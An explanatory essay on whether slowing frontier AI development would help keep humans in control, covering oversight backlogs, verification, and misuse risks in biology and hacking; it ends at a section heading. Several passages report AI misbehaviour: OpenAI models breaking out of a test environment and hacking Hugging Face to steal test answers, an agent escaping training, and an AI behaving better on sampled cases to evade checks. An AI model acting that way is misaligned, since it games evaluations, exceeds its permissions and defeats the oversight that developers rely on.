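# Would Slowing AI Development Keep Humans in Control?

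## What a slowdown is and what it is meant to protect

A slowdown in AI development, which its supporters also call pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier models improve. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time; in late 2026 the leading ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People who favour a slowdown think these companies are building and selling AI faster than anyone can oversee it. They argue that slower progress would help preserve human control, meaning people's ability to understand, correct, restrict or stop AI systems, and societies' ability to decide how to use them. Critics expect a slowdown to fail, sacrifice too much or give power to the wrong people. For years the idea belonged mainly to sceptics and academics. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety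 slowdown*, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies took it up.

Whether a slowdown would help keep humans in control depends largely on who could use the extra time. If frontier models improved at half the present rate, who could check or stop something that they can't now?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a rough measure of the present rate of AI development. It tracks the length of tasks that models can complete on their own in half of attempts, measured by the hours a person would need. That length was doubling about every four months, after earlier doubling every seven. Anthropic's best model of early spring managed 12-hour tasks. At the four-month pace, that would rise to 96 hours in a year, which is more than two working weeks. At half the pace, with a doubling every eight months, it would rise to about 34 hours, most of a working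 week. Capabilities would therefore still grow substantially at half speed, at a rate slightly slower than the earlier trend.

Outside testers would benefit most clearly. METR, an independent group that produces these measurements, found that one Anthropic model could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. At half speed, METR would have twice as long to write them before models outgrew them. Anthropic's own engineers would gain less. Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and human review had become a bottleneck. Slowing the development of new models would not reduce the amount of code that existing models write. Legislators would gain more than the engineers but less than METR. If the trend held through a two-year Congress, halving its speed would mean that task length grew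 eightfold instead of 64-fold. Even eightfold growth would be fast for political institutions, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Control by whom, over what

These beneficiaries differ because "human control" covers three separate abilities.

One is a developer's ability to correct its own model, which means noticing when the model does something nobody intended and then changing it or shutting it down. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the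 more capable of the two, so the company could still stop the model. But OpenAI was slow to notice what had happened, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

A government's ability to govern developers is a separate matter. That same summer, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of a third. Officials could stop a release, but according to Nolan, they had few rules for when they would do so and offered little transparency about it.

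The third ability is a whole society's ability to reverse its dependence on AI once firms, agencies and households have arranged themselves around it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, seem to mean this when they write of preserving "humanity's control over its own future" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. This ability can shrink even if people keep control of every individual model. By Axios' count, roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, which would make retreat expensive even for a government that wanted it. Some people would not mind the loss. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei has rejected this view.

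A measure can strengthen one of these abilities and weaken another. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments and companies to be able to hold AI back when safety requires it. One of his main worries is that international restraint would concentrate power over AI. A government might then control its AI developers very well while its citizens lost control of the government.

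### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown lowers the rate of improvement but lets development continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing does not mean halting training; companies would take long enough to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The term "slowdown" does not specify what the new rate should be slower than. Dean W. Ball, who signed a statement in favour of pacing, supports a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). He expects AI to accelerate its own development and wants to restrain part of that acceleration, so halving the present rate would go well beyond what he supports.

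A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving models above a specified level. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of a pause, says a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A ban has no fixed end and stands until stated conditions are met. The signatories of a 2025 statement on superintelligence, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, would lift their proposed ban only after there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

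Real proposals can fit more than one of these categories. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It calls this slowing down, but for a company hoping to build such a system by 2030, the delay would be almost the same as a ban. Altman and Brockman propose that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could move as fast as it liked between limits, but might wait months or years at one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check.

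### Where a brake could act

A frontier model starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters until the model becomes good at predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection. The model then attempts tasks such as programming, and the training software reinforces whatever succeeded. Staff test the model and often use it inside the company before its release. The company can offer the model through its own servers, which lets it monitor and restrict use or withdraw the model, or it can publish the parameters. If it publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can run or change it and nobody can recall it.

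Much of the current concern is about models that run as agents. A program gives the model a goal and some tools. The model writes a command, the computer executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. This can go on for hours without a person approving each step, and Anthropic describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

Building better models is development, and putting models to use is deployment. A brake can act on either, at four points.

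The earliest point at which a slowdown could be applied is the supply of chips. Frontier research, training and everyday use all need large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage. A limit on chips would affect everything they are used for, including safety research.

A limit on training runs is narrower. It is usually measured by the total computation that goes into a run, which the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) describes as a good proxy for a model's power. Companies have recently limited their own training. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its training environment, and Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until January 2027 at the earliest. Outsiders would find such a limit hard to police because,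 Anthropic warns, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Internal use falls between development and deployment. A company that uses its newest model for research is deploying it, and this speeds up development of the next one. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model may do such work, reported by Lotz, is a slowdown of internal use.

The US government intervened at the release stage in the summer of 2026. Release is the most visible stage and the easiest one at which to enforce a rule, but it comes late. The more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no rule about releases would have applied to it.

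A brake on development has the opposite gap, because it does not restrict models that already exist. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities stay at their June 2026 level. In its example, one model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, more than the software's owners could quickly repair. Some proposals therefore combine both brakes. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes limiting the computing power for AI research and also taxing deployment once models reach certain capabilities. He argues that a plain pause does not gain the most time when time matters most.

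### From a dismissed idea to an open letter

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace criticized a double standard among people who feared extinction from AI. They would spend careers trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismiss slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious. Her first guess was that AI should "probably" be slowed, but she did not insist on it. She used "slowing down AI" broadly, to cover a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from dangerous work to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until researchers had good reason to trust them.

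Grace answered the objection that nobody holds back a valuable technology with a list that includes nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food. She noted that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her examples show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that so much of a country's stock market depends on.

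She also questioned the assumption that rivals must race. In her simplest model two sides each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. That is a standard arms race, in which building always pays. Grace then added a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, at a cost of ten units to each side. One side's expected results become:

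| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to copy the other side. Holding back yields 0 rather than −1 if the rival holds back, and building yields −6 rather than −10 if the rival builds. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only while the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, that threshold falls to about 8%. Grace stressed that her numbers were invented, and the model doesn't show which game real companies and countries are in. But it shows that a race is not a given, and that much depends on how dangerous each side believes AI to be.

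The idea reached the public three months later, in March, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not act. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The proposal did not cover other AI research or products already on the market. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no laboratory paused.

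The letter's drafters conceded within days that the measures they wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build political will. Amodei has since objected on different grounds, writing that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them for such dangers, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now thinks that studying current models is useful and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who accepts this argument could reject the 2023 pause and still want a slowdown today. The argument is weaker against the letter's other purpose, giving lawmakers and regulators time, because they could have started work without more capable models.

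### Four positions and four disputed questions

Amodei speaks for people who would slow frontier AI development without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for doing so. Others want development to stop. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training at a November 2026 panel (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states prevent superintelligence from being built until developers can build it safely. Opponents of any slowdown object that people would lose benefits from AI and that enforcers would gain power. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told the same panel that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". A fourth camp cares less about how fast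 the frontier moves than about where people use AI and under what rules.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. The first is whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. If it has, a slowdown that would be adequate this year may come too late next year; otherwise, the case for urgency is weaker. The second is whether researchers and institutions can use the extra time to improve control, since a slowdown achieves little if they can't. The third is whether competing companies would slow down together, because a company that slows alone mostly changes which one leads. The fourth is whether the United States can slow down without being overtaken by China, whose developers, according to Axios, are closing the gap with open-weight models that no government can recall.

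## The argument that automation outruns the institutions that oversee it

Many supporters of a slowdown start from a mismatch of speeds. A company can double the work its AI systems do by renting more chips, while a regulator or an engineering team may need years to find and train people who can check that work. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems increase their output faster than people can increase their capacity to check it.
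2. Some of this output is unsafe to rely on until a person has checked it.
3. When output arrives faster than people check it, unchecked work piles up.
4. Once the pile is large enough, people start to approve work they have not examined.
5. People therefore keep the formal power to refuse but lose real control over what happens.

*We Should Slow Down*, a blog post in favour of pacing, argues more loosely that rapid change will strain social institutions that are already fragile, and that slowing down would give people a chance to adapt.

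Unchecked work must pile up if AI produces work faster than people check it, but the argument's other premises could be false. People might use AI tools to check faster. They might also refuse to approve anything they haven't read, in which case a backlog would cause delay without reducing human control.

### Older versions of the argument

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much and recommended choosing technologies that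 people could still correct later. Fast development makes correction harder because it leaves less time between the first signs of harm and full dependence on the technology.

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, who edited a 2011 book on it with two colleagues, gave two causes. Legislators tend to write laws as if technology will stay roughly the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. Slower AI progress would narrow the gap, but it would not speed up a legislature that is slow for other reasons.

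In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machines and take over in an emergency. Taking over requires skills that operators lose without practice. Operators also cannot stay alert for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell in real time whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

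Psychologists later used the term automation bias for a related habit, trusting a machine's advice over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that was usually right. They missed problems the aid failed to flag, and they often followed its wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it. This experiment is the best support for the claim that people approve what they have not examined, and it suggests they may do so even without a backlog.

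In "Policy on the AI Exponential", published in June 2026, Amodei applies Collingridge's dilemma to his own industry. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take, so it asked mainly for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules and worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind. He also admits that acting early has a drawback, because a company following a fixed list of safety requirements could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little.

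In the same essay, Amodei expects AI to produce so many drug candidates that they will jam the American and European regulatory systems, which typically take seven to eight years to process a new drug. Regulators don't approve drugs they haven't examined, so this backlog would make patients wait longer for good medicines, but it wouldn't cause anyone to lose control. The effect of a backlog depends as much on whether the institution blocks or allows unchecked work by default as on the length of the queue.

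### A backlog in numbers

Suppose an office receives 100 AI-written safety reports a day and its staff can check 40. The backlog grows by 60 a day. The staff can check 14,600 reports a year, so after 244 days the backlog would take them more than a year to clear, even if no new reports arrived.

Halving arrivals to 50 a day would postpone that point to 1,460 days, or four years. Doubling the staff instead, to check 80 reports a day, would have the same effect, because the date depends only on the ratio of arrivals to checks. The larger staff would check twice as many reports in those four years, but would also have twice as many waiting at the end, 29,200 instead of 14,600.

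Unlike either of these remedies, slowing the frontier mostly affects how quickly arrivals grow. The table gives the number of days until the backlog exceeds a year's work, first with steady arrivals and then with arrivals that start at the same level but double every year.

| | Steady arrivals | Arrivals doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 243 | 183 |
| Half the arrivals | 1,460 | 410 |
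| Twice the staff | 1,460 | 410 |
| Half the growth rate | 243 | 207 |

Halving the growth rate gains only 24 days for an office that has already fallen behind, but much more for one that is still keeping up. An office that receives 10 reports a day and can check 40 will reach its limit in two years if the number of reports doubles every year, and in four if it doubles every two years. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, could shorten the doubling time further.

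The model is crude, since real checkers improve and some reports matter far more than others. But it suggests that a slowdown is most useful for protecting oversight that still works. Where checkers are already overwhelmed, limiting the use of existing AI systems or adding checkers should help more.

### Software flaws: 174 found, 20 reviewed, three fixed

The best-documented backlog of this kind is in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in their software. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to its maintainers, many of them volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real.

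Daily rates can be calculated from earlier figures on the same dashboard. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,008 reviews as of 26 August. Shortly afterwards, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Over roughly the next 68 days, Anthropic's models found about 174 possible flaws a day, outside firms reviewed 20, and maintainers fixed three. At that pace, the firms would need more than four years to review what the models had already found. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

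Counts of the fixes differ. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard lists more fixes for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched. On either count, maintainers have fixed fewer than one in eight reported flaws.

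There are also signs of adaptation. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to Anthropic's first totals, which were carried by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list. By November the share had doubled to 12%, although the number of unpatched reports had roughly tripled to almost 4,500. Large companies have done better. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Cornelißen (2026), replying to VulnCheck in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger omits fixes that partners make quietly in their own products. The backlog has so far done little visible damage. VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of attackers exploiting two of them.

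The ledger is therefore strong evidence that unchecked work piles up, but much weaker evidence that people approve it without checking. The security firm SRLabs predicts that when verification falls behind, teams will focus on closing items instead of reducing risk. But at least one maintainer has kept checking carefully. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. With the help of his tools, he examined 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Stenberg had to do that work himself, however. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all of them. This reduced Anthropic's backlog but added to the maintainers' own.

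### How one conference changed its rules

An institution can also control how much work it accepts. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, with a committee of 99 researchers who select the papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The conference had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. In November the public list of submissions contained 1,665, or about 17 per committee member if each paper has only one reader. Submissions to other conferences are growing too. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000, triple the number from a year earlier.

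STOC's committee had voted for new rules before the papers arrived. No one may author more than five submissions, and submissions are public and name their authors. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides, but a visible human author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk.

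The video rule is clever because it makes each submission require human time again. A model may produce a proof overnight, but somebody then has to understand it well enough to talk about it for 20 minutes. The rules also increase the capacity to check submissions, because these are public and reviewers can use language models on them without breaching confidentiality. People remain responsible for every decision. The computer vision conference CVPR links papers to reviewers in another way, by letting each author submit at most one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference.

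It is too early to know how well this works. STOC's total was still above the top of the committee's forecast, nobody knows how many papers would have come without the rules, and authors will not hear decisions until February 2027. A conference has advantages that most overseers lack. It can turn away papers it has no time to understand, though it will miss some good ones. Its committee can also vote to change the rules before the next meeting, whereas Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act.

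### A thousand targets in a day

Military commanders have less room to let a queue build up. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled command and intelligence software. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Planners may have examined many of the first day's targets months earlier, so the pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Such early examination is less likely for the 12,000 or so targets that followed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

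On that first day, missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that a US airstrike had been a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. President Trump blamed Iran, and as of September the US military had not officially accepted responsibility.

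People disagree about AI's part in this. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its findings. Despite that headline, the officials named several causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

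Some of these causes have nothing to do with automation. Staff cuts weaken checking at any speed, and in 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps, with no AI involved. The argument about automation gains support if Bloomberg is right that officers used Maven for work that had once taken analysts hours. Petraeus could also be right, since a person can make the final decision without having had time to examine the evidence, which is the situation the argument predicts. Minab remains a plausible but unproven example until the Pentagon publishes its review.

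### When machines can check machines

After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The added verification illustrates the obvious reply to the argument, which is that if machines can do more work, they can also do more checking.

The reply works if the checker has evidence that the first system lacked. A program that compares a target list with this week's satellite images might detect that a building has become a school. If it relied on the same old database instead, it would repeat the mistake, and commanders might then trust the result more because two systems had produced it.

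Automated checking works best when a test is easy to run and conclusive. In mathematics, a small program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof is. Security tools can often run an attack to see whether it succeeds. But a real flaw can still be unimportant. Garrity found that, among the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, so someone still had to check Claude's judgement.

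Checking a sample of an AI system's work can take fewer people than checking all of it. The office that can check 40 reports a day could let an AI system handle all the reports and have its staff re-examine a random sample, which would reach 1,000 reports after 25 days. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the system was wrong in fewer than about three cases in 1,000. That holds whether the system handles 100 reports a day or 100,000, so in this case human checking can keep up with machine output.

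Sampling measures common errors well but is bad at catching rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including no catastrophic decisions. Sampling also fails if the AI system can tell which cases people will examine and behaves better on those. Staff must also still be able to recognise errors, a skill that Bainbridge would expect them to lose as the machine takes over their work. To preserve that skill, the office would have to pay people to keep doing some cases by hand, which is slower. Competitors that skip this expense will look more efficient until something goes wrong. This is one way that gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence through delegation to AI, could happen without anyone choosing it.

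## How small groups could cause large-scale harm

Some supporters of a slowdown worry more about deliberate harm than about institutions falling behind AI, because AI may let a few people do what once took an army or a government.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that small groups could cause large-scale harm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), long before today's AI models. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, so in practice only states have managed it. Joy expected that someone with the right knowledge could use genetics, nanotechnology or robotics without a large facility, and that a small release could grow into a disaster because the products might copy themselves. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and argued that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies.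 Self-copying nanomachines still don't exist, and the essay's warnings about biology have held up best.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that draws it. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear explosions from everyday materials. He called this a type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that a handful of people who want it can cause it. In type-2a, powerful actors such as states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology, for instance because whoever strikes first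 wins. In type-2b, a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up, as in a worse version of climate change. In type-0, a technology carries a danger that nobody notices until it is too late.

A type-1 vulnerability depends on what Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual, the small fraction of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Ordinary policing catches many criminals only after the crime, which would be too late in this case. Bostrom thought states might need something close to universal surveillance to stop all of these people in advance. He sketched a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. Other vulnerabilities would require much stronger global governance. Bostrom did not claim to know that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he recognised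 that a tyrant could use such surveillance. He also doubted that humanity could give up technological development in general, and preferred to hold back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This is closer to a selective slowdown than to a general one.

### A thousand people or a million

Suppose N people have the means to attempt a mass attack, and each has a probability p of trying in a given year. The chance that all of them hold back is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1−(1−p)^N.

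| Yearly chance that one person tries | 1,000 capable people | 1,000,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

Nobody knows the probability p that a person with a dangerous capability would use it to cause large-scale harm, and the overall risk depends heavily on p. But for any small p, spreading the capability from a thousand people to a million makes a remote risk much larger, even if the newcomers are no more malicious than those who already had it.

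The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they copy each other, join cults and read the same manifestos. If the million people were split into groups of ten that always acted together, the chance of an attempt in the middle row would fall from 63% to about 10%, though each attempt would involve ten people. The formula also gives the chance of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred works, the same million people produce about a 1% chance of a successful attack each year. AI could therefore raise the risk both by giving more people the means to try and by making their attempts more likely to work.

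### Beginners in the laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability people gain from AI, compared with having only the internet. In biology, they measure it with harmless tasks that resemble parts of weapons work.

AI greatly improves beginners' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

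In a real laboratory, the effect almost disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

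The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one from those models looks unlikely.

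Newer models may do better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got the plan right but only 12 had completed the task, so poor lab skills looked like the main problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Their success rate was therefore 41%, about twice what the original data implied. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so better plans might not have helped the rest as much. Still, the AI models had given a lot of wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

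The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a large panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out too early to include the laboratory trial. It described the evidence on uplift as mixed. One developer's study had found that AI helped substantially with tasks standing in for the acquisition of a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no help. Even a large uplift would not make an attack likely. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

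### Money and scientists were not enough

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known example of what a determined private group can do. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, and its leader wanted mass death. It tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as investigators know it made nobody seriously ill. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. The cult was more successful with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands, though this fell far short of the catastrophe it had wanted. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, found that the cult's rigid hierarchy had distorted its weapons work.

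Sceptics of AI uplift use cases like this one to argue that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to write down, so a chatbot can't pass it on. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise describes skill rather than knowledge as often the main barrier for an untrained person.

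Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term lumps together very different skills. Experts may need years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes, but a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

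That number is also a problem for their argument. If so many people have the basic skills and almost none attempt a mass attack, either those skills are not enough or very few people who have them want to carry one out. If few want to, p is tiny, and giving the skills to more people like them would add little risk. But the people who gain the skills through AI may not be like biology graduates, since some would seek them in order to do harm.

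Aum's story doesn't settle the matter either, because a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of its mistakes, and AI could advise a future group. It might be most useful to people who already have laboratory skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of working scientists using Claude for biological research that could have harmful uses. In one, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, so the cases show how much AI can speed up experts' paperwork and planning but provide no evidence about terrorists or beginners.

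### Attacks that once took a team

Hackers do not need a laboratory, and a model that runs as an agent can carry out the steps it recommends. The evidence on hacking with AI comes mainly from competitions and incident reports, which have no control group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software for a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. However, a state could have hired people to do that work, so the case is stronger evidence that AI lowers the cost of attacks than that it lets more groups carry them out.

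The 2026 cases involve smaller players, including a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI models, and criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of these criminals collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

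This goes a little beyond the evidence. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and nobody knows what the same people would have managed without AI. Affiliates of an established criminal group are also not beginners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was more cautious. It found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and that its effect on the total number of attacks was unknown. It also reported no known real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face five months later.

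Defenders can use the same abilities. A model that can find a software flaw for a thief can find it first for the software's owner, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that broad restrictions on AI for security work could leave defenders weaker. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to write a fix and get every user to install it, which the Glasswing figures show can be slow. In biology, defenders can also use measures that have little to do with AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases and cleaning indoor air. Many of these work regardless of who the attacker is, but most take years to put in place.

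### When leaders need fewer followers

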